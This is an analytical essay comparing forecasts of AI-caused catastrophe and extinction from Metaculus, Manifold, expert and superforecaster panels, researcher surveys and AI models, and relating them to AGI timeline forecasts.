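The Ragnarök series opened in October 2018, but Metaculus calculated its earliest published totals on 10 February 2021, from 1,820 predictions. Besiroglu published the same kind of table on the EA Forum and updated it twice. All three versions use the retired Metaculus Prediction, so they can't be combined with the community predictions above.

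| Date | AI catastrophe | AI near extinction | Catastrophe from the other listed causes, added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 10.64% |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 6.63% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 6.54% |

Between June 2022 and September 2023, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe doubled, and that of near extinction from AI slightly more than doubled. The total for the other causes hardly changed, so the increase was specific to AI.

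The forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled from June 2022, but it rose by only 54% from February 2021, when *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* first appeared. The 2023 post describes the June 2022 numbers as the estimates "when I first posted this", but an audio version preserves the original 2021 table.

Other people's work also repeats old figures. Hadshar's post on the 2022 forecasting tournament quotes Metaculus figures from February 2021, which were 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction. The tournament began in June 2022, the month of Besiroglu's lower figures.

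The 2023 post contradicts itself as well. Below the new table, a sentence puts the total risk at about 17% for a catastrophe and about 1.9% for near extinction. Adding up the table's seven catastrophe figures gives

6.16 + 1.52 + 1.52 + 2.86 + 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.62 = 12.70%

and adding up its near-extinction figures, with no entry for natural pandemics, gives

3.39 + 0.13 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.00 = 3.66%

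Treating the causes as independent lowers the first total to 12.16% and barely changes the second. Neither total is close to the one given in the sentence. The figure for AI alone, 3.39%, is well above the supposed total of 1.9%.

The 1.9% is probably left over from June 2022, when the near-extinction figures added up to 1.87%. The claim that AI is at least five times as likely to cause near extinction as all the other risks combined is probably also from 2022, when the ratio was just over five (1.56% against 0.31%). By 2023 it was more than twelve. Another sentence calls nuclear war and engineered pathogens the most likely causes of a catastrophe, which was true only in the 2021 table. The 17% doesn't match any of the three tables. The current table is therefore a better source to quote than the text around it.

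### The fall in the near-extinction forecast

One Metaculus page from October 2024 shows all three factors of the calculation, so it is a good starting point. The third factor, the chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near extinction, later moved the most. The June 2026 column uses the catastrophe forecast from November 2025.

| | October 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
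| Global catastrophe | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| AI is the cause, if one occurs | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Near extinction, if AI is the cause | 68% | 22% | 30% |
| Implied AI catastrophe | 11.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Implied AI near extinction | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Implied AI catastrophe short of near extinction | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

The implied risk of near extinction from AI fell by about three-quarters in ten months. If only the third factor had changed, the risk would have fallen from 7.5% to 2.4%. The drop in AI's share of catastrophes lowered it further, and the higher forecast for catastrophes of any kind raised it slightly.

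The implied risk of an AI catastrophe fell by only about a fifth. The implied probability of an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity but leaves more than 5% alive (last row) almost doubled. Forecasters were still worried about AI, but they had mostly moved probability from the worst disasters to lesser ones.

Metaculus' direct question on extinction doesn't show a similar fall. Its forecast was 1% in January 2025, partway through that decline, and still 1% that autumn. The forecast that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive rose from 1% to 2%, though few people had answered that question.

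### Changed minds or a changed crowd

Suppose 200 forecasters average 60% on a question. A year later the same people average 55%, and 100 newcomers average 25%. The overall average is now 45%, a fall of 15 points. Five of those points come from the original forecasters lowering their estimates, and the other ten come from the newcomers joining.

To do this calculation for a real question, we would need each person's forecast at both dates. The published totals don't include those forecasts, but they contain some clues.

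The near-extinction question opened in January 2019 and attracted 226 forecasters in almost six years, or about 39 a year. It gained another 83 in the following year, while the forecast was falling. Because the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, these newcomers could have caused the whole fall without anyone changing their mind. If none of the first 226 people had updated their forecasts, and all the forecasts were still active, the newest 83 would have held about 93% of the weight.

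Some of the earlier forecasters surely did revise, so 93% is an upper limit for that group. But it shows that we can learn little from comparing 2024 with 2025 about what the people who said 68% now believe.

Even a few new forecasters can move the median. Metaculus's forecast that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe fell from 36.9% with 380 forecasters to 30% with 384. The newest four forecasts out of 384 carry about 10% of the weight. If all four were very low, they would have pulled the median down to roughly 32%, judging by the earlier range, and a few revisions by others could account for the rest of the drop.

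When the near-extinction forecast fell from 57% to 45%, its lower quartile fell from 24% to 13%, but its upper quartile only fell from 88% to 86%. Many of the people who expected an AI catastrophe to kill nearly everyone evidently still did. The upper quartile of the forecast for AI as the cause fell further, from 75% to 50% by August 2025, so either the forecasters with the highest estimates had lowered them or newer forecasts had outweighed theirs.

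A median is especially unstable when forecasters are split into camps. If 51 people say 80% and 49 say 10%, the median is 80%. If two people switch from 80% to 10%, the median drops to 10%, while the mean only falls from 45.7% to 44.3%. The near-extinction forecasts aren't split as neatly as this, but at one point half of them were below 24% or above 88%. A modest change in the mix of forecasts could have moved the median a long way. The mean was 60% in October 2024, and a mean from August 2025 would help show whether opinion had shifted as much as the median did.

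The catastrophe forecast rose from 33% to 35% between October and November 2025 with 413 forecasters both times, which makes newcomers a less likely explanation for the rise. Unless arrivals and departures cancelled out, some existing forecasters must have changed their predictions.

### Old forecasts and new formulas

The community prediction can move when someone withdraws their forecast, even if no one joins or changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus' FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%.

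Reaffirming a forecast can have a similar effect. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits a user's existing forecast as a new one. If a pessimist uses it on a question she last visited in 2019, her old forecast becomes the most recent and gains a lot of weight.

Under Metaculus' default rule, forecasts on the catastrophe question expire after about eight years, so any not renewed since October 2018 would have started to expire in late November 2026. Losing them should make almost no difference, because with 413 forecasters, the older half carry only about 0.2% of the total weight.

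The community prediction weights forecasts by their order rather than their age, so it stays the same if nobody submits a forecast for two years. A flat line can therefore mean that forecasters keep looking at the evidence and reaching the same answer, or that they have stopped looking. The near-extinction forecast was 30% in both October 2025 and June 2026, but it probably reflects current opinion, because 20 people joined in between and they alone could have held about 45% of the weight.

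A weighted forecast about AI in 2100 could also change because some of its forecasters had predicted an election well. The 11.1% implied by the community predictions of October 2024 is nearly double Besiroglu's 6.16% from September 2023, but much or all of the difference could come from the formula. Bots are unlikely to have caused changes in the community prediction, since Metaculus leaves them out by default.

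Manifold has no formula for combining forecasts, but changes to its rules on interest and loans can move prices in its extinction markets even if no trader changes their mind.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of September 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled between Besiroglu's tables of June 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes all three events.

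The timing fits this explanation, as does the flat total for the other causes. But the two tables give no figures for the period between them, so we can't use them to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or the statement. Changes in when people expected AGI could also have contributed. The crowd was growing too, with predictions in the series rising from 1,820 in February 2021 to around 5,000 by the latest version of Besiroglu's post. News about AI may have persuaded existing forecasters or brought in people who were already worried.

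The same news can also push people in opposite directions. For example, the reaction to GPT-4 reassured some of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' debate. A small overall change could therefore result from large individual changes that cancel out.

None of these events can explain the timing of the later fall, since they all happened more than a year before it. The headlines beside Metaculus's question in September 2024 included a scientist's warning that OpenAI's new o1 model was "particularly dangerous", but the near-extinction forecast was much lower within months. It went from 68% to 57%, then 50%, then 45%, which looks more like a steady decline than a reaction to one announcement. There is no reading between the 45% and August's 22%, so the forecast could have dropped suddenly in mid-2025.

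Market prices also fell after 2023. If the 25% in Stat Significant does come from Dillard's market, that market's price roughly halved by early 2025. The price of Yudkowsky's market on extinction before 2030 fell too, though some of that drop would be expected because less time remained. Excitement about GPT-4 may have raised prices in 2023 and then worn off, but Manifold also cut the value of its currency during those years, and we can't tell from the prices alone which mattered more.

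Anthropic researchers issued public warnings in September 2026. The latest readings from Metaculus and Manifold are from June, so they can't show whether the warnings changed the forecasts.

Someone with access to the full timelines could test this by comparing the last forecast before the warnings with those from the following days and weeks. The number of forecasters on each date would show whether many new people had joined. The questions about the death toll of a nuclear or biological catastrophe are a useful comparison, because news about AI gives people little reason to change those forecasts.

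Waiting a few weeks before drawing a conclusion would also be worthwhile. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that after a move, forecasts on questions with few predictions tend to move back, while those on the largest questions tend to drift a little further in the same direction. A jump on the near-extinction question, which has 329 forecasters, might therefore partly reverse, while the first reaction on the extinction question, which has about five times as many, might be too small.

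## Comparing crowd forecasts with surveys, expert panels and superforecasters

The latest Metaculus forecasts imply an 8.8% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe before 2100. On almost the same question, the median forecasts of superforecasters, AI experts and AI models range from about 2% to 12%. The widely quoted figure of 5% comes from a survey of AI researchers about a different outcome.

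### Who else has answered

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

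The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a standing panel repeatedly. When it launched in late 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute reported that in the May and June 2026 survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

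The institute's dashboard of AI forecasts, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), takes the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one per model family. On September 10, 2026, it used two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). Their median forecasts for an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

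AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

### Matching the outcome, the deadline and the date

Manifold's 14% is the probability of extinction, so it is comparable with the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, and with the 2% that Metaculus forecasters gave to AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. LEAP's 5% is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so it shouldn't be compared with Manifold's figure.

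The AI Impacts figure doesn't match either outcome, because the question has no deadline and also counts people losing control of their future without dying. The missing deadline may not matter much, since AI Impacts gave other respondents, chosen at random, a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Separating extinction from disempowerment is harder. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. The researchers' figure for extinction alone is therefore probably below 5%, and could easily be below the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave.

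A third version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. Wording alone can therefore produce the difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are best compared with Besiroglu's Metaculus table from June 2022, which listed a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe. Metaculus's forecast was then close to the superforecasters' (2.13%) and far below the AI experts' (12%). By 2026 it was higher than that of LEAP's experts, though part of the rise may come from Metaculus's change of formula.

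Some percentages from LEAP aren't probabilities of an event. In one question, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. An expert could answer 23% because they were unsure whether progress would be rapid, or because they were certain that 23% of the panel would call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported the result as an ordinary probability and corrected it after criticism. The catastrophe forecasts don't have this problem, because the experts estimated those probabilities directly.

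More recent surveys of researchers can't replace the 2023 one. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that the existential threat was not a major concern. But a researcher who puts extinction at 5% could still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but that result can't be converted into a probability of extinction either. The experts in the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did give probabilities, but for disasters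 much smaller than extinction, since $100 billion of losses counts as catastrophic in that study.

The table gives the figures for 2100 unless it says otherwise. "Catastrophe" and "extinction" mean those caused by AI.

| Group and date | How they were chosen | Pay or score | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2025 to June 2026 | Anyone who chose to answer (413 and 468 people for the first two factors of the catastrophe figure, 76 for extinction) | Points | 8.8%, implied | 2% |
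| Manifold traders, June 2026 | Anyone who chose to trade (814 people) | Play money | | 14% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Record of accurate forecasts | Incentives to predict others' forecasts and to persuade | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Recruited through universities, companies, risk organizations and online advertising | Same as the superforecasters | 12% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Picked from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy | No possible score on this question until 2100 | 5% | |
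| AIRO, September 2026 | Four top-scoring AI models | None | 12.3% | |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues (2,778 replies) | $50, whatever they answered | | 5%, including disempowerment, no deadline |

### Where the groups agree and where they don't

The forecasts of an AI catastrophe made in 2025 and 2026 are 5%, 8.8% and 12.3%, fairly close together for a question like this. The extinction figures range from 0.38% to 14%, so the highest is about 37 times the lowest.

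Most of that range comes from Manifold. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters, 23% for Metaculus and 25% for the AI experts. These are ratios of medians, and the Metaculus extinction figure comes from only 76 people, but they suggest the groups disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how likely a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everybody. If Manifold's traders also thought a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, their 14% extinction forecast would imply a 56% chance of a catastrophe, far above any other group's figure in the table.

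The similarity between Metaculus and LEAP is partly a coincidence. Metaculus forecasters give a 35% chance to a catastrophe from any cause, and LEAP's experts give 10%. But AI accounts for a quarter of the total on Metaculus and half of it on LEAP:

- Metaculus: 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.8%
- LEAP: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

Metaculus forecasters put the overall danger to humanity at 35%, 3.5 times the 10% given by LEAP's experts, but they attribute a quarter of it to AI, while LEAP's experts attribute half. If Metaculus forecasters adopted LEAP's 10% and kept AI's share at a quarter, their figure for AI would fall to 2.5%. If LEAP's experts adopted Metaculus's 35% and kept AI's share at half, their figure would rise to 17.5%.

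AIRO gives a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and AI accounts for about 65% of that risk. All other causes make up less than seven percentage points, which is close to LEAP's five and far below the 26 on Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast is unusual for its high risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other non-AI causes, not for its risk from AI.

Different definitions of catastrophe don't explain this. A slow disaster has to be worse to count on Metaculus than on LEAP, which should make the Metaculus figure lower.

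### Who takes part

Between 2022 and 2026, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe fell from 12% to 5%. This is probably because FRI asked different experts, since AI became far more capable in those years and no obvious development would have made experts less than half as worried. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists who mostly didn't choose their careers because of AI risk.

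Self-selection can have a much larger effect than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than average. But the audience also chose from ranges instead of entering a number, and the adapted question asked them to imagine AI development continuing unimpeded, so self-selection may not account for the whole gap.

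AI Impacts took more care than most to avoid this. It wrote individually to around 20,000 researchers and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 15% took part. That response rate alone can't establish how common a view was among the researchers contacted. If half of the respondents gave 5% or more and no nonrespondent would have, only 7.5% of those contacted held that view.

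Other evidence makes such an extreme bias unlikely. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were afraid of AI, yet their median was also 5%.

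Metaculus and Manifold have no such checks, and their users choose which questions to answer, so self-selection could explain why both have higher figures than LEAP. It wouldn't explain why Manifold's extinction price is seven times the Metaculus forecast, unless the two sites attract very different people.

### Knowledge of AI

In the tournament, AI experts gave extinction a probability eight times as high as superforecasters did. The AI Impacts survey offers only weak evidence that this gap arises because people who understand AI can see a danger that others miss. Its respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to the rest, or somewhat higher.

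LEAP also gives reason to doubt that superforecasters dismiss harm from AI because they know too little about it. Its superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster, with a threshold of 50 deaths, slightly more likely than its experts did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed about unprecedented outcomes, where technical knowledge may be of limited help.

The experts still have relevant knowledge, but the forecast depends on both how capable AI systems become and whether governments react in time. An engineer who expects AI systems to become much more capable may be right about that and may still be no better than anyone else at judging how quickly governments will act.

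### Money, points and reputation

Incentives don't explain the pattern well. The payout problem should lower forecasts wherever forecasters earn money or points, but Manifold, where the problem is worst, has the highest extinction figure. The long wait until 2100 may have kept Manifold's price too high.

AI Impacts paid respondents $50 regardless of their answers, which removed the reason to lie but also any reward for thinking hard. The tournament went furthest in trying to reward careful thought. Its organizers used reciprocal scoring and collected each person's own beliefs separately. Superforecasters and experts faced the same incentives, but their forecasts of catastrophe still differed by a factor of six, so different incentives can't explain the gap.

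### When 5% means "a small chance"

Few people have practice with probabilities far below 1%. In an experiment that FRI reported with the tournament results, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn a forecast of 5% into about one in 20 million.

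The new format may have pushed people toward tiny numbers just as the old one pushed them away, so this result may not undermine every survey in the table as much as it seems to. Someone who has just read about lightning may think their answer should be similar to the examples. AI Impacts adds that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others gave 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have meant a tiny number.

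A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made a milder and more convincing version of the criticism, suspecting that many respondents put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". On another AI Impacts question, about the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. The mean fell from about 14% to 9%. If people use 5% for any small chance, the median can stay the same even when opinions change.

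AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) bet on whether the median in that survey will be above 5%. In March 2026 the results were still unpublished, and the market's creator said the deadline would move. A copy of the market page from about that time shows a 69% chance of YES, with 49 traders. Unlike a bet on extinction, this one can pay traders who expect a high median. But a median of 6% would be enough for YES, so the market mostly measures whether the researchers' median will rise above 5%, a round number.

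Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the survey's extinction questions. A question that mentions only extinction may well make that outcome seem more plausible. However, half of the respondents had considered everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and all four wordings produced a median of at least 5%.

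Superforecasters probably have the least difficulty with small probabilities, since they estimate probabilities regularly. This could explain why their extinction figure is well under 1% when almost every other group's is a whole-number percentage, but it doesn't show that their figure is correct.

### Are the AI models repeating what people wrote?

AIRO's forecasts would be more valuable if they were independent of the human ones, but Kauk (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

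The models can't have learned a consensus from people who disagree this much, but a model trained on all of their writing might produce something like an average. The figure of 10% is between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Agreement between AIRO and a human panel is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two panels that had never seen each other's forecasts.

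The choice of models also affects the estimates. In Kauk's study, they rose with price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% for one at the highest. Price is only a rough guide to capability, but AIRO uses the most capable models it can get, so its forecasts may be higher than the average across all models.

With four models, replacing one can also move the median a long way. Their forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two add up to 12%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. If a new model that also gave 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would drop to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed.

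### Why months of argument changed so little

The tournament's organizers wanted experts and superforecasters to learn from each other. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They wrote long explanations and had an incentive to persuade. At the end, the two groups were still about as far apart as before.

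This is surprising, because even slight respect for the other side should move a low forecast. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% decides there is a 10% chance that the experts' 3% is the better estimate. Her new forecast is

0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.64%

which is about two-thirds higher. An expert who gives the superforecasters the same 10% drops only from 3% to 2.74%. Most of the convergence should therefore have come from the superforecasters.

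The superforecasters may have already allowed for the experts' views, since warnings about AI were well known in 2022. They also had a reason to discount those views, because people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. The experts could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, and that this may be little guide to how well they can forecast a technology that doesn't exist yet.

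Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that forecasters had given the subject too little time or attention. Rosenberg and colleagues' later project was partly a test of this. After 80 hours on the subject, the median skeptic had moved only as much as if they had given the worried group's forecast a weight of less than one in a thousand, so a lack of discussion can't have been the main obstacle to agreement.

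The disagreement seems to have survived because it was mostly about the distant future and what counts as evidence, which a few more weeks of discussion won't settle. Skeptics gave more weight to how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity and how slowly societies usually change. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about creating something more capable than people.

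## Linking forecasts of when AGI arrives to forecasts of catastrophe

Between June and early December 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI almost three years closer, from February 2033 to 15 April 2030. Whether an AI catastrophe has also become more likely depends on what forecasters mean by AGI and on how much the danger varies with its arrival date.

### What Metaculus counts as AGI

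The April 2030 date comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), which about 1,900 people have answered. To count, a system has to meet four conditions, including robotic skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics is lagging, so an AI could do most remote work and still not count. But the definition doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system that meets it might be unable to do most remote jobs. For catastrophe forecasts, the looseness seems the bigger problem, because an AI that can't follow a long plan is unlikely to take over.

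Another Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), set a lower bar in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder, a single system must explain how it works, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures. It must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, so an AI far better at mathematics than any student could fail because it had trained on too many.

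| Date of forecast | General AI: median (middle half of the forecast) | Weakly general AI: median (middle half) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Jan 2032 (Jul 2027–Apr 2043) | |
| February 2025 | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | |
| June 2025 | | Feb 2027 (Nov 2025–Dec 2029) |
| Late October 2025 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Oct 2027 |
| June 2026 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) |
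| Autumn 2026 | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) |
| Early December 2026 | Apr 2030 | |

The general question had 1,437 forecasters at the start of this period. The weak question had 1,645 in June 2025 and about 1,800 by autumn 2026.

Both dates used to be much further away. In 2020, the median forecast for general AI was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder reported that the forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and within about a year moved again to January 2026. It has stayed one to three years away since.

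FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) points out that forecasters who can tell which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. That is a reason to think the current median forecast of April 2030 is still too late. But anyone who moved to an earlier date in February 2025, when the median was also April 2030, would have seen the crowd move its forecast three years further into the future by October.

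The dates don't fit together very well either. In autumn 2026, 357 Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, but it would be odd for a superintelligence to fail a test of general AI.

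LEAP's experts gave much later dates for a more demanding kind of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an AI on sale to the public that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly every non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such an AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen lowers the chance by 2050 to 40% (0.80 × 0.50) and moves the 50% date to the late 2050s.

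### Multiplying dates by risks

To turn AGI dates into a catastrophe forecast, divide the future into periods and add up

P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives in that period)

In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives from 2025 to 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% from 2040 to 2059 and 15% from 2060 to 2099.

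The question grew out of *Forecasting thread*, an online discussion in which one contributor estimated the risk for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive, then weighted each estimate by the chance of AGI arriving in that period. The contributor put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, falling gradually to 45% if it arrived after 2060, and the chances of arrival in the five periods at 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. This gave an overall risk of 50.45%.

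The next table does the same with the Metaculus risks and three sets of AGI dates. The chances come from drawing straight lines between the published quartiles. Metaculus' quartiles give little information about the decades after 2040, and LEAP's give little about the years before 2030, so those entries are rough guesses.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance, June 2026 dates | Chance, autumn 2026 dates | Chance, LEAP's dates |
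| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 50% | 30% | 42% | 4% |
| 2030–39 | 28% | 41% | 38% | 16% |
| 2040–59 | 16% | 17% | 12% | 32% |
| 2060–99 | 15% | 8% | 5% | 28% |
| Later or never | Left out | 4% | 3% | 20% |
| Total risk | | 30% | 34% | 16% |

For the June dates, the sum is

0.30 × 50% + 0.41 × 28% + 0.17 × 16% + 0.08 × 15% = 30.4%

By autumn the median date had moved just over two years earlier, which raises the total to 34.3%. Switching to LEAP's definition and dates halves the total, although the risk for each period stays the same. The risks in the second column apply to only one definition of AGI, so combining them with dates for another can make the total wrong by a factor of two.

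All three totals are far above the 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe that the Ragnarök questions imply. Different AGI arrival dates can't explain the difference. Even if AGI had a 96% chance of arriving between 2060 and 2100, when the risk is lowest, the total would be 14%.

The outcomes differ, since existential risk usually includes disempowerment without deaths and the question about AGI runs until 2125. But for 30.4% and 8.8% both to be right, about 70% of the existential catastrophes would have to fall short of the 10% death threshold or come after 2100. I think it's more likely that the question about AGI attracted more worried people. In autumn 2026, a different group of 168 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

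### When an earlier AGI means more risk

The four-point rise in the example comes almost entirely from the second column, where the risk depends on when AGI arrives. If the risk were 20% whenever AGI arrived, the total would rise only from 19.2% to 19.4%, because Metaculus forecasters already thought AGI was nearly certain to arrive before 2100. With the risks from *Forecasting thread*, which vary less with the arrival date, the total rises from 52.7% to 54.4%.

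When a catastrophe forecast has a closer deadline, AGI arrival dates affect it even if the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives. The chance of AGI before 2030 rose from 30% in the June forecast to 42% in the autumn one. If AGI carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe followed immediately, the chance of catastrophe before 2030 would rise from 6% to 8.4%. Someone who accepts LEAP's 20% chance of no AGI this century also has more room to raise the 2100 figure, because shifting some of that probability to a date such as 2080 adds risk before 2100.

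So an earlier AGI date makes catastrophe likelier only if early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, or if AGI moves from after the deadline to before it. The news that changed the date must also not have made AGI safer. If the date moved because researchers had found a way to build AI that was both more capable and easier to control, the figures in the second column should fall as well.

### Whether the two kinds of forecast have moved together

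| | Median date for general AI | Implied AI catastrophe by 2100 | Implied AI near extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Jan 2032 | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | Apr 2030 | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| October 2025 | Jun 2033 | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | Feb 2033 | 8.8% | 2.6% |

The catastrophe forecast rose in early 2025, when the forecast date for AGI moved closer, and fell when that date moved further away again. Similarly, Besiroglu's figure for an AI catastrophe doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, after the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved many years earlier. The near-extinction forecast, however, fell in early 2025 even though the AGI date had moved closer.

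The delay in the AGI forecast is also too small to explain most of the fall in the catastrophe and near-extinction forecasts. In the worked example, a shift of just over two years changed the total by about a tenth, so the three-year delay during 2025 might explain a fall of 15% or so. The catastrophe forecast fell by a third and the near-extinction forecast by more than half. New forecasters with lower estimates probably contributed to the rest of the fall.

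The latest catastrophe forecasts are from June 2026, before the forecast date for AGI moved earlier again. If forecasters agreed with the risks in the worked example, the implied 8.8% should have risen to about 10% by now. If it hasn't, some forecasters may think timing makes little difference, or may have seen good news about safety that offset the earlier date. They may also not have revisited the question about AI as the cause of a catastrophe, which had 45 comments in June, compared with 654 on the general AI question.

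### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's experts forecast catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for an AI catastrophe:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
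| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
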